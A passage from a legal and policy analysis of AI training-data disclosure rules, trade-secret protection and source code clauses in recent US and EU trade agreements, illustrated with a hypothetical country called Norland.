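- **Data generated by other AI models:** it must name the general-purpose models that produced the data, if they are on the market.

The developer must also explain how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. If it scraped two million domains, it must name 200,000 of them. The list might include a site that hosts pirated books, but a novelist could not tell from the summary whether the developer took her novel from that site.

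Before the template appeared, *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality* (Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal, 2025) suggested that a developer could comply by stating that it had used about ten billion tokens (words or parts of words) from public news sites, Wikipedia and social media. That statement would not satisfy the template, because it names none of the news sites.

Authorities can ask for much more. On request, a developer must give them technical documentation that covers how it obtained, selected and filtered its data, and the authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version with the information they need to comply with the Act. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary.

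### California's law and xAI's challenge

California passed its training data law, AB 2013, in 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets that includes:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which they may give as a range
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
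- whether they bought or licensed the data
- how they cleaned or processed the data, and for what purpose.

Unlike California's SB 53, AB 2013 has no provision that lets developers redact trade secrets.

xAI, the company that developed the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague. These are claims under the United States Constitution, not under a treaty. TRIPS would not have helped xAI, because it obliges a state to protect foreigners rather than its own companies.

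The claim about compensation relies on cases that Kilic recounts. In 1984, in a dispute over pesticide data that Monsanto had given to a regulator, the Supreme Court recognised that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Publishing the data could require compensation if the company had submitted them while the law promised secrecy, but not if it had submitted them knowing that the regulator might publish them. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled against a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose the additives in their cigarettes. The court objected that the state could publish a recipe merely because doing so "could" benefit public health.

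xAI can argue that AB 2013 similarly upsets its expectations, since the law reaches models it released before the law existed. In March 2026, however, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described in general terms why datasets are valuable, without showing that the law would expose a particular trade secret of its own. His decision left the law in force but did not settle the case.

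### Secret, valuable and guarded?

The judge's objection applies under TRIPS too. Article 39 protects information only if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The EU's trade secrets directive has the same three conditions.

| Information | Secret? | Valuable because secret? | Guarded? | What the EU makes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
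| List of sources | Often, as a list | Mainly if it contains unusual sources | Varies | Large public datasets and the top 10% of scraped domains |
| Composition of the dataset | Usually | Usually | Usually | Broad size ranges |
| Filtering method | Yes, unless the developer uses public tools | Usually | Usually | Measures on opt-outs and illegal content |

Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), an analysis by a European non-profit, argues that data anyone can download are not secret. That is true, but Article 39 can still protect a developer's choice of which data to use.

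The list may still have little commercial value. A rival that already scrapes most of the web learns almost nothing from seeing Wikipedia on a competitor's list. It would learn more from the name of an obscure archive that improved a model's performance in chemistry. Some developers may also have trouble showing that they guarded such a list, because they may not have one. Buick cites a Washington Post report that many companies keep no internal record of their training data, for fear that it could become evidence against them.

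A dataset's composition is a stronger candidate for trade secret protection, because a competitor can use the proportions directly. OpenAI disclosed that about 60% of GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl and 3% from Wikipedia. Without such figures, a competitor might have to train several models to find a good mixture. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish exact proportions.

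The filtering method has the best claim to trade secret protection. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) compares the instructions that tell a crawler which pages to look for and which to discard to a recipe. The EU's template requires developers to disclose only the resulting sources. Many different filters could have produced those sources, so a rival could not confidently infer the instructions from them. California comes closer to exposing the method by asking developers how they processed their data, but a statement that they removed duplicates and spam would reveal little.

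Margoni and King accept that some private datasets are trade secrets in their own right, such as a collection of medical images that a company paid doctors to label and keeps under strict control. The template protects such datasets by allowing developers to describe them in general terms.

### Developers' objections and the replies

CCIA, an American technology trade group, has argued that trade secrets in training data need protection "at all costs". According to Bonadio and colleagues, other industry groups warn that too much detail in a summary of training data would give competitors "the keys to the kingdom". Small developers also worry about the expense of preparing one.

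Open Future replies that CCIA misdescribes the duty, because a summary does not let anyone reconstruct the data. It adds that EU law allows a state to require disclosure even of a real trade secret if the public interest justifies it. It wants developers to justify secrecy for each kind of information instead of claiming it for everything. But its proposal would also have made developers publish details of their filtering, for which their claim to secrecy is strongest.

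Kilic answers by pointing to other industries, where companies have claimed trade secrecy very freely. In Texas, fracking companies claimed it 10,120 times in reports on 12,140 operations between April 2011 and December 2012. The figures show how routine such claims can become when nobody checks them, though not how many were unfounded.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. Idaho cut many disabled people's home care by 20 to 30% and refused to explain the calculation, calling it a trade secret. After a court ordered disclosure, the method turned out to be a set of unreliable spreadsheet formulas. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that the people who design such systems may use secrecy to conceal poor decisions, so their reasons for secrecy need independent scrutiny. Cofone and Strandburg think states can ordinarily require disclosure of training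 data characteristics without harming innovation.

Margoni and King propose that an authority, rather than the developer, should decide what is secret, giving reasons that a court could review. The developer would publish the main sources, file the sensitive details confidentially and give evidence for each claim of secrecy. They take the idea from a case about a credit-scoring company that had refused to explain its assessment of a customer. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to give the allegedly secret information to an authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

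The analogy is imperfect because the customer had a right under data protection law to information about a decision that affected her, whereas Article 53 gives an individual novelist no right to ask what is in a training set. The proposal would also need officials with the time and skill to examine many claims. It is still a better safeguard than letting the developer decide alone, and it would produce the specific evidence that xAI's case lacked.

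Margoni and King make a stronger argument that the AI Act's confidentiality rules restrict what authorities may pass on but do not excuse a developer from publishing the summary. EU law also treats disclosures it requires as lawful. This is a good answer to a developer in an EU court, but not to another government at the WTO, because a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach of TRIPS.

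### Publication and confidential filing under Article 39

On the narrow reading of Article 39, which covers only dishonest commercial conduct, both publication and confidential filing are permissible.

On the broad reading, a state may not destroy a trade secret by ordering its publication. A developer's government would still have to show that the summary contained a trade secret. A challenge to the EU's template would probably fail, because the template omits the filtering method and exact proportions, though it might succeed if the listed domains included an unusual source. A law that required developers to publish every source, its share of the data and the complete filtering method would be much harder to defend.

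Confidential filing is therefore safer, even though it covers more valuable information, because the filtering method stays secret after an official reads it. Giving documentation to companies that build on a model is riskier than filing with an authority, because some of those companies may compete with the developer. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring them to sign confidentiality agreements.

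Norland's summary names only the main collections and websites, so it would probably be acceptable on either reading. If Norland's officials needed the proportions or the filtering method, they should ask for them confidentially.

### Could a trade clause cover training data?

The usual source code clause probably does not cover training data, but it does cover the scripts developers use to filter that data. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to disclose those scripts.

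Recent United States agreements go further by protecting "proprietary knowledge" as well as source code. A developer could plausibly argue that this includes its dataset's composition and its filtering method. The phrase may even cover information that is not a trade secret, since it does not mention Article 39's three conditions. The pending arbitration over Canadian seismic data could offer some guidance, because the claimants rely on the same words in NAFTA.

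Such a clause could also remove the advantage of confidential filing, which helps under Article 39 because the information stays secret. If a clause forbids a state to require access at all, requiring developers to show the information to a regulator may be a breach unless an exception applies. The commitments bind the partner country, so they would not stop California from demanding the same information from American developers.

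The technology industry wants trade policy to cover training data explicitly. In October 2025 CCIA (2025) sent the US Trade Representative (USTR) a list of 516 barriers to digital trade in 61 countries, including barriers to AI development. USTR uses such submissions for its annual report on trade barriers, which guides its enforcement. In an October 2025 comment, CCIA listed "forced disclosure of source code, algorithms, model weights and training data" among the threats to AI services sold across borders, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026).

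CCIA named the four separately, which weakened any argument that "source code" already includes the other three. Its request also did not distinguish between publishing a list of websites, making a confidential filing and handing over a whole dataset. Such a submission creates no legal duty, but the United States can press a country to change a law that breaks no treaty. *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, by the American consumer group Public Citizen, calls the annual report "a value judgment" about which public policies matter.

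In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky asked USTR to remove the source code clause from USMCA and to reject lobbying for wider secrecy over model weights (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026).

### What an author can do with a summary

Buick argues that transparency cannot settle open questions in copyright law, because it only helps authors enforce the rights they already have. The same disclosure therefore helps an author more in some countries than in others. Suppose a summary reveals that a developer copied a novelist's website. In Japan she usually has no claim, because the law permits training and does not let her opt out. In the United States she would have to persuade a court that the use was not fair. In the EU she would have a claim if she had opted out and could prove that the developer copied her pages anyway.

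Even in the EU, Buick expects individual authors to gain little. The summary does not identify individual works, and the EU's text and data mining exception lets developers keep their copies only as long as they need them, so the evidence may be gone. Negotiating with millions of authors would also cost more than most of their works would earn. He predicts that developers will instead buy licences from large publishers, which may pass on little of the money. He wrote before the Commission published its template, but the template's list of domains does not solve these problems.

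Matulionyte's *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* similarly concludes that summaries work for some datasets and not for others. Neither author opposes disclosure. Buick considers it necessary but insufficient, and notes that it also helps outsiders look for bias in the data.

The argument matters for trade law if a state has to justify a disclosure rule under an agreement's general exceptions, because a panel would ask how much the rule contributes to its aim. A country that lets developers train freely could hardly defend the rule as copyright enforcement, though it might defend it as a way to detect discrimination. Norland has a better case because its authors have a right to payment. But to divide the money fairly, its public board would need records of individual works, not just the names of the main collections, and developers could file those records with the board in confidence.

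## The agreements of 2025 and 2026

The United States and the European Union still put source code clauses in their trade agreements, but their clauses have diverged. The newest American clauses protect much more than source code, bind only the partner country and rely on tariffs for enforcement. The European clauses have stayed closer to the older pattern. A law that demands model weights, like Norland's, can therefore breach an American clause while complying with a European one.

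The American clause appears in the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, which the Trump administration has signed with ten partners since October 2025. Each agreement sets an American tariff rate for the partner's goods and commits the partner to change some of its rules. According to Manak's *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*, Congress has no role in the agreements. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) reprints the source code provisions of all ten, which share nearly identical core wording.

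### More than source code

The partner country may not require "U.S. persons" to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business in its territory. It also may not require them to buy, use or prefer a particular technology.

USMCA bans only conditions on importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The new clause's phrase, "doing business", is broader. Suppose a government let an American company build a data centre only if it showed officials the source code of a chatbot it sold elsewhere. The new clause would cover this demand, but USMCA probably would not. A government would have a weak argument that keeping one model off the market is not a condition for doing business because the company can still sell its other products. Selling the model is itself business, and a company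 with only one model would be shut out completely.

The words "other proprietary knowledge" matter more for AI. Under the older clauses, a developer has to argue that model weights are a kind of source code, which they probably are not. The new clause also lets it call them "a particular technology" or "proprietary knowledge". Only one of these two terms has to fit, and a trained model is a technology in the ordinary sense of the word. The developer could therefore still rely on the clause if a government argued that weights are not knowledge because nobody can read billions of numbers.

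The word "other" implies that everything on the list is proprietary, which helps governments in some cases. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download would not count as proprietary. A model's answers to a regulator's queries probably would not either, because the developer sells the same answers to every customer.

NAFTA's investment chapter also protected "proprietary knowledge", but only against transfer to a person in the host state's territory, so a government could argue that a ministry was not a "person". The new clause does not specify a recipient, so it covers both a handover to a ministry and access for a private auditor.

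The Malaysian agreement is less clear about whom it protects. Its main text, as reproduced on the *Malaysia* page of the World Trade Institute's treaty database, does not define "U.S. persons". An American developer's Malaysian subsidiary is a Malaysian company, so Malaysia could place a duty on the subsidiary alone and say that it had demanded nothing from a U.S. person. The developer would answer that the subsidiary could obtain the weights only from its American parent.

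The ban on requiring a particular technology could limit rules on labelling AI-generated images. A government could still require labels that computers can detect, but it could not make American companies use a watermarking program written by its own state laboratory.

None of the ten provisions places a matching duty on the United States. Taiwan's comes closest, because both sides affirm that American authorities have no such measures in place against Taiwanese persons, but the United States does not commit to refrain from adopting them later. California could therefore demand model weights from a Taiwanese developer, which Taiwan could not do to a Californian one.

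### Exceptions that vary by country

All ten agreements let a regulator or court require a company to preserve its source code, "or an algorithm expressed in that source code", and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The authorities must guard against leaks. The wording comes from USMCA, where it probably does not cover routine checks before release.

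Another weakness of the exception in the new agreements is that it is narrower than the ban. In USMCA, both cover source code and algorithms. The new ban also covers technology and proprietary knowledge, but the exception still mentions only source code and algorithms. Read literally, it would let a regulator investigating a hiring system that rejected qualified women demand the code but not the weights, which would be more informative. The regulator could reply, as under the CPTPP, that it doesn't need the exception if it backs its order with a fine instead of a ban on sales.

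Public Citizen's *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* (2026) objects that Indonesia's agreement bars regulators and independent experts from reviewing source code and algorithms as a condition of market access. This describes the ban accurately but omits the exception for specific investigations. The objection is stronger for independent experts, since the exception names only regulators and courts.

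| Partner | Excludes government purchases? | Exceptions besides specific investigations | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | None | Not in force (September 2026) |
| Bangladesh | Yes | Negotiated contracts | Under review by a new government (September 2026) |
| Cambodia | No | None | Not ratified (September 2026) |
| Ecuador | Yes | None | Unclear |
| El Salvador | No | None | Unclear |
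| Guatemala | No | None | Unclear; preparing to comply (August 2026) |
| Indonesia | Yes | None | Not in force (September 2026) |
| Jordan | No | None | Unclear |
| Malaysia | Yes | Negotiated contracts, critical infrastructure, changes to code, financial supervision | Declared void by Malaysia's trade minister (March 2026) |
| Taiwan | No | None | Not ratified (September 2026) |

According to CCIA's summary, most of the agreements exclude government procurement, but only five of the ten texts it reprints do. In the other five countries, a public hospital that wanted to see a diagnostic system's code before buying the system would have to argue that requiring this for one contract does not make it a condition for doing business in the country.

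Malaysia obtained the widest exceptions. It may require access to software used for critical infrastructure, but only to the extent that the infrastructure needs this access to function. The exception refers to "software" rather than source code, so it might cover the weights of a model that controls a power station. Malaysia may also require a company to change source code where this is necessary to comply with the law.

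The exception for financial supervision is broader because it exempts whole measures from the ban. Malaysia's central bank could require lenders to submit their credit-scoring models, including the weights, to keep banks sound. It would have more difficulty justifying this requirement as a way to prevent discrimination against borrowers, since the agreement's footnote on the exception refers to the safety and integrity of financial companies and payment systems. No exception covers routine testing of a general-purpose chatbot.

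Malaysia could try to rely on two broader provisions. One recognises the parties' rights under the WTO agreements, including the right to pursue public policy objectives, but the WTO's general exceptions excuse only breaches of WTO rules. The other is a footnote confirming that Malaysia "has the right to regulate in the public interest". The footnote is attached to a promise not to discriminate against American digital services, so it may not apply to the source code provision. The main text of Indonesia's agreement has neither provision (WTI, *Indonesia*, 2026).

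Public Citizen calls the Malaysian footnote "paltry" and adds that governments failed in 47 of the 49 WTO cases in which they relied on a similar general exception. However, those cases cover only laws that another government thought worth challenging.

### Accepting American certificates

Most of the agreements also restrict product testing. Malaysia must admit without further testing American goods that meet American or international standards, or have passed American or international testing procedures. If the United States doesn't require independent testing of a product, Malaysia must "facilitate the acceptance" of whatever procedure American law uses instead.

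The duty clearly covers AI inside a physical product. If American regulators had approved a hospital scanner with a diagnostic model, Malaysia could not insist on testing the model on Malaysian patients before allowing the scanner in. The rule on products without independent testing could affect a talking toy that runs a language model. Bangladesh's version is stricter on exporters because it applies only if a government or internationally accredited laboratory has certified the goods. Indonesia must let accredited American bodies test and certify information and communications equipment.

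These provisions cover only goods, and a chatbot used over the internet is a service. CCIA expects them to help companies deploy "AI-enabled hardware, cloud infrastructure, and connected devices" abroad. It is right about hardware, including data-centre servers, but a cloud service is not a good. Downloaded weights are harder to classify, since WTO members have never agreed whether a download is a good. Even if it is, the provisions would apply only if the United States had a relevant standard or testing procedure that the model had met.

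On services, Cambodia and Taiwan promise only not to impose new barriers that treat American suppliers worse than domestic or other foreign ones. Argentina, Indonesia and Jordan make the same promise and must also address existing barriers that "undermine reciprocity". A new safety test that applied equally to every developer would not normally breach the promise on new barriers. Ecuador made a broader promise to refrain from new barriers "that restrict U.S. services suppliers", regardless of how other suppliers are treated. An Ecuadorian testing law could therefore breach the agreement even if it treated local developers the same way.

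All ten agreements also forbid discrimination against American digital services. Public Citizen fears that Indonesia will be unable to adopt any rule that technology companies call discriminatory, even one that applies to companies from every country. Indonesia could respond that its promise on digital taxes forbids discrimination "in law or in fact", while its promise on digital services omits those words. This suggests that a neutral rule on digital services is safer than a neutral digital tax, though no tribunal will decide whether that reading is correct.

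### Tariffs instead of a panel

None of the ten enforcement provisions sets up a dispute panel. If one party considers that the other has broken the agreement, it may take action under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". Bangladesh's provision specifies a sanction that only the United States may use, which is to restore its original "reciprocal" tariff on some or all Bangladeshi goods. The other provisions give both parties the right to act, but Guatemala, for example, could not put much pressure on the United States by raising tariffs.

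Canada could defend an AI law before a USMCA panel and win. Under the new agreements, the American government decides for itself whether a routine inspection is "specific" enough or whether weights are proprietary knowledge, so a partner with the better legal argument could still face a tariff. The United States is constrained only by its own law and interests, which may include preserving the agreement.

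Complying with its agreement gives a partner little protection. Nine of the ten agreements say that nothing in them prevents a party from imposing additional tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade practices or national security. Either side can also end the Malaysian agreement with 180 days' notice and the Indonesian one with 30.

The Malaysian and Indonesian agreements also restrict the two countries' negotiations with others. Malaysia must consult the United States, and Indonesia must communicate with it, before entering a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If either signs a broader trade agreement with a country that jeopardizes those interests, the United States may terminate its own agreement with the signatory and restore its tariff. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that Malaysian critics objected to this "poison pill". Malaysia is negotiating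 a trade agreement with the EU, and the United States could object if it considered that agreement a threat.

### What the Supreme Court changed

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow the president to impose tariffs. The government stopped collecting tariffs under the Act four days later. Trading partners had accepted the agreements largely to reduce those tariffs. Indonesia, for example, had signed on 19 February to lower the US tariff on its goods from 32% to 19%.

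The president replaced the emergency tariffs with a 10% surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which briefly left Indonesia better off than under the deal it had signed. As Manak explains, a Section 122 surcharge expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it, cannot exceed 15% and cannot target particular countries. The United States therefore could not have used it to punish one country for an AI law. In May a trade court held the surcharge unlawful but blocked its collection from only three importers, and the government appealed, according to news alerts on Walczyk's *USTR Ambassador Greer Signs U.S. – El Salvador & Guatemala Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

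The government can still impose tariffs on a single country under Section 301 of the same act, after investigating that country's trade practices. This process is slower than an emergency order, but it doesn't require an agreement to be in force, and USTR announced several investigations after the ruling. The ruling therefore weakened the tariff threat behind the agreements but didn't remove it.

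Tariff threats over digital rules have continued. Lincicome (2026), in *Trump’s Vaunted ‘Trade Deals’ Are Much Less than Meet the Eye*, notes that in April President Trump threatened new tariffs over digital services taxes in Britain and other European countries. Britain's agreement with the United States is not legally binding. A government that wants to inspect American AI models may have to consider the risk of a tariff whether or not it has agreed to a source code clause.

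### Which agreements are in force

Each agreement takes effect only after both sides have completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, wrote on 3 September that the EU tariff deal was the administration's only recent deal that was both binding and in force. That deal is not an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, so if he is right, none of the ten clauses was binding on that date.

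His account is well supported for most of the ten. Indonesia says its agreement never entered into force, Taiwan has not ratified, and Bangladesh's new government is reviewing a deal that its predecessor signed three days before an election. *Before You Read the China Deal, Check the 2025 Trumpian Trade Deals* (Baldwin, 2026) reports that Cambodia has not ratified either. *Acuerdo con Estados Unidos* (Muñoz Pederzoli, 2026) reports that Argentina still had domestic steps to complete on 17 September.

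Guatemala seems to be moving ahead with its agreement. In July, *Luego de decisión sobre aranceles, Guatemala debe acelerar aplicación del Acuerdo* (Smith, 2026) reported that an approval was still missing. A month later, the government and business groups were planning how to comply (Smith, 2026, *Gobierno y sector privado inician acciones para cumplir con el Acuerdo*). The positions of El Salvador, Ecuador and Jordan are less clear.

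Malaysia's trade minister declared its agreement "null and void" in March. RANE considered the agreement's legal status unclear because neither side had given written notice of termination. But Malaysia had never ratified it, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*, so the source code clause had not taken effect and Malaysia did not need to terminate the agreement.

The United States is negotiating more of these agreements. Colombia opened talks in August, according to Pulzo's *Explican cómo es el acuerdo (de plata) que adelanta Colombia* (2026). On 17 November, the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026) confirmed a deal with Thailand. The two governments must still review the legal text before signing the full agreement, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Thailand sign statement to eliminate tariffs on U.S. exports*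 (2026).

### Europe's clauses and the Indian dispute

The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore took effect in February 2026, and the EU signed one with South Korea in June. Both agreements have articles on source code. The EU concluded negotiations with Canada in October, but the text is unpublished. It also released the text of a much larger trade agreement with India in February. In September the Cato Institute expected the Indian agreement to take effect later in the year.

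Article 9.9 of the India–EU free trade agreement bars the parties from demanding source code as a condition for importing, exporting, distributing, selling or using software, or products that contain it. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) describes two exceptions. Authorities may seek access for processes such as investigations, inspections, examinations and court proceedings, if they have a legitimate policy objective and keep the code confidential. Competition authorities may obtain targeted access to remedy a violation or address barriers to entry in digital markets.

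Kushe's main objection is that both exceptions are reactive. Indian regulators could examine a lending or medical system after something had gone wrong, but would have no clear right to test it before release or audit it regularly afterwards. The objection is serious because a biased system can affect millions of people before anyone opens an investigation. But the words "inspections" and "examinations" may permit more than Kushe thinks. Jones and colleagues read a similar list in the UK's agreement with Ukraine as covering checks before sale, because it does not require a "specific" investigation. India could make the same argument if its agreement also lacks that requirement.

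Listing import, export, distribution, sale and use makes the ban narrower than the one in the EU's agreement with the UK, which covers demands of every kind, including court orders. Kushe argues the opposite, that the list closes gaps a more general clause would leave open.

Kushe considers it unfair that the EU can examine AI systems under Article 74 of its AI Act while the trade agreement restricts India. But the source code clauses in EU trade agreements normally bind both sides. If this one does, the AI Act does not exempt the EU from it when the software belongs to an Indian company. The EU has an advantage mainly because it has passed an AI law and India has no equivalent. Article 74 applies to systems already on the market and lets authorities request source code only after other checks have failed. India could adopt a similar rule and defend each request as an investigation. It could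 also copy the EU rule that lets assessors examine a model's parameters before sale, since parameters probably do not count as source code.

India's agreement with the UK took effect on 15 July 2026, as Kashmir Reader's *India-UK trade pact comes into force* (2026) reports. Kushe prefers the agreement's source code provision, Article 12.15, because of two footnotes. One protects algorithms embedded in source code but not the same algorithms in other forms, such as documentation. The other expressly recognises "algorithmic accountability" and lets authorities require companies to preserve their code and produce it for investigations, inspections and enforcement.

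The footnote on documentation resembles the one in the UK's agreement with Ukraine. Kushe fears that without it, companies will claim the EU agreement protects their logic in any form, though that claim would be weak if the text protects only source code. The footnote on accountability does less to address the main objection, which is that the EU text prevents routine checks before release. Kushe describes this footnote as a way to audit a system after an incident, so it does not clearly allow those checks.

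Kushe wanted India to secure a right to assess high-risk systems before release and a duty on companies to keep logs and records of inputs and outputs. The agreement should also have said which version of a constantly retrained model an audit applies to. India needs treaty wording only for the parts that involve source code. A domestic law could already require companies to keep logs and to save a fixed copy of each version. The agreement provides for a review after five years, which gives India a chance to reopen the rest.

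### The North American review

The United States, Mexico and Canada had to review USMCA jointly in July 2026 and decide whether to extend it beyond 2036. That month Senator Warren and Representative Schakowsky asked USTR to remove the source code clause and to refuse requests to protect model weights. The technology industry wants trade policy to cover weights and training data as well as source code. CCIA regards source code clauses as "technology transfer safeguards" that keep companies' core assets from regulators as well as competitors.

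Removing the clause would mainly free Canadian and Mexican regulators to inspect American software before it goes on sale. USMCA already lets American regulators inspect American code, so they would gain only the freedom to inspect Canadian and Mexican software, which is a much smaller part of the AI market.

The USMCA clause has an exception, which its defenders can cite, that permits but does not require governments to demand code for a specific investigation. The exception gives regulators no new powers, so a Canadian regulator can use it only if Canadian law authorizes the regulator to order a developer to produce its code.

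Adding model weights to the USMCA clause would change much more than deleting the clause. USMCA probably does not protect weights today, so Canada can require developers to submit them before release. If negotiators added weights to the ban but not to the exception, they would reproduce the mismatch found in the newer agreements.

The review has become part of a wider trade conflict. Talks between the United States and Canada collapsed on 22 August, and both countries then imposed new tariffs. In late September, Baldwin still listed Canada and Mexico among the countries that had negotiated without reaching a deal.

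### Britain's unfinished digital deal

Britain's *Economic Prosperity Deal* with the United States, announced in May 2025, commits the two governments to negotiate ambitious terms on digital trade. It does not itself restrict British AI laws because, by its own terms, it is not legally binding. A separate technology deal followed in September 2025 but has been on hold since December. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee found no progress on digital trade, according to Lincicome.

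Critics and supporters of a future British commitment are therefore arguing about a text that does not yet exist, and its effect would depend on which existing clause the negotiators followed. American developers currently have no source code clause to rely on in Britain. A clause like the one Britain agreed with India would protect their source code but expressly leave regulators some room for algorithmic accountability. The wording in the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade would also protect their weights, and might stop Britain from requiring access to a model before release. The British government has tested advanced models with developers' cooperation. Neither clause would affect such voluntary tests, but the second would make it difficult to legally require them before a model could be sold.

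### Norland's laboratory under each model

If Norland signed an agreement with the United States like Indonesia's, it would probably breach it by requiring American developers to submit weights before release. That requirement is a condition for doing business, and secret weights are probably a protected technology or proprietary knowledge. The exception for investigations would not help, because the weights are not source code and the test is routine.

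Under the WTO's rules on services, Norland could improve its defence by examining weights at the developer's offices instead of taking a copy. Either approach would breach the American clause, which bans required "access" as well as transfer. Hiring a private laboratory would not help either. Norland could still query the model as an ordinary customer does, or require developers to publish the results of their own tests, but then it would have to trust tests it could not fully check.

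Norland could also let a developer release a model first and demand the weights later, during an investigation, with a fine for refusing. An occasional order is easier to defend, because the company may keep selling while it contests the fine. If Norland fined a developer every month until it handed over the weights, the developer could fairly argue that the fines were in effect a condition for doing business.

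Under an agreement with the EU like India's, Norland could probably keep applying its duty to French and German developers, because the clause covers source code and Norland's law requires only weights. The laboratory should still accept a working program without its source code, because the clause would apply to that code. If the EU disagreed, a panel could settle the dispute.

If Norland signed both agreements and exempted only American developers from the test, the EU could complain under the GATS that French developers still had to hand over their weights, because the GATS, like TRIPS, has a most-favoured-nation rule. The GATS makes an exception for trade agreements that open up most services between the parties, but an agreement like Indonesia's, with a short list of promises by one side, would be unlikely to qualify. To comply with both the American agreement and the GATS, Norland would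 probably have to exempt every foreign developer.
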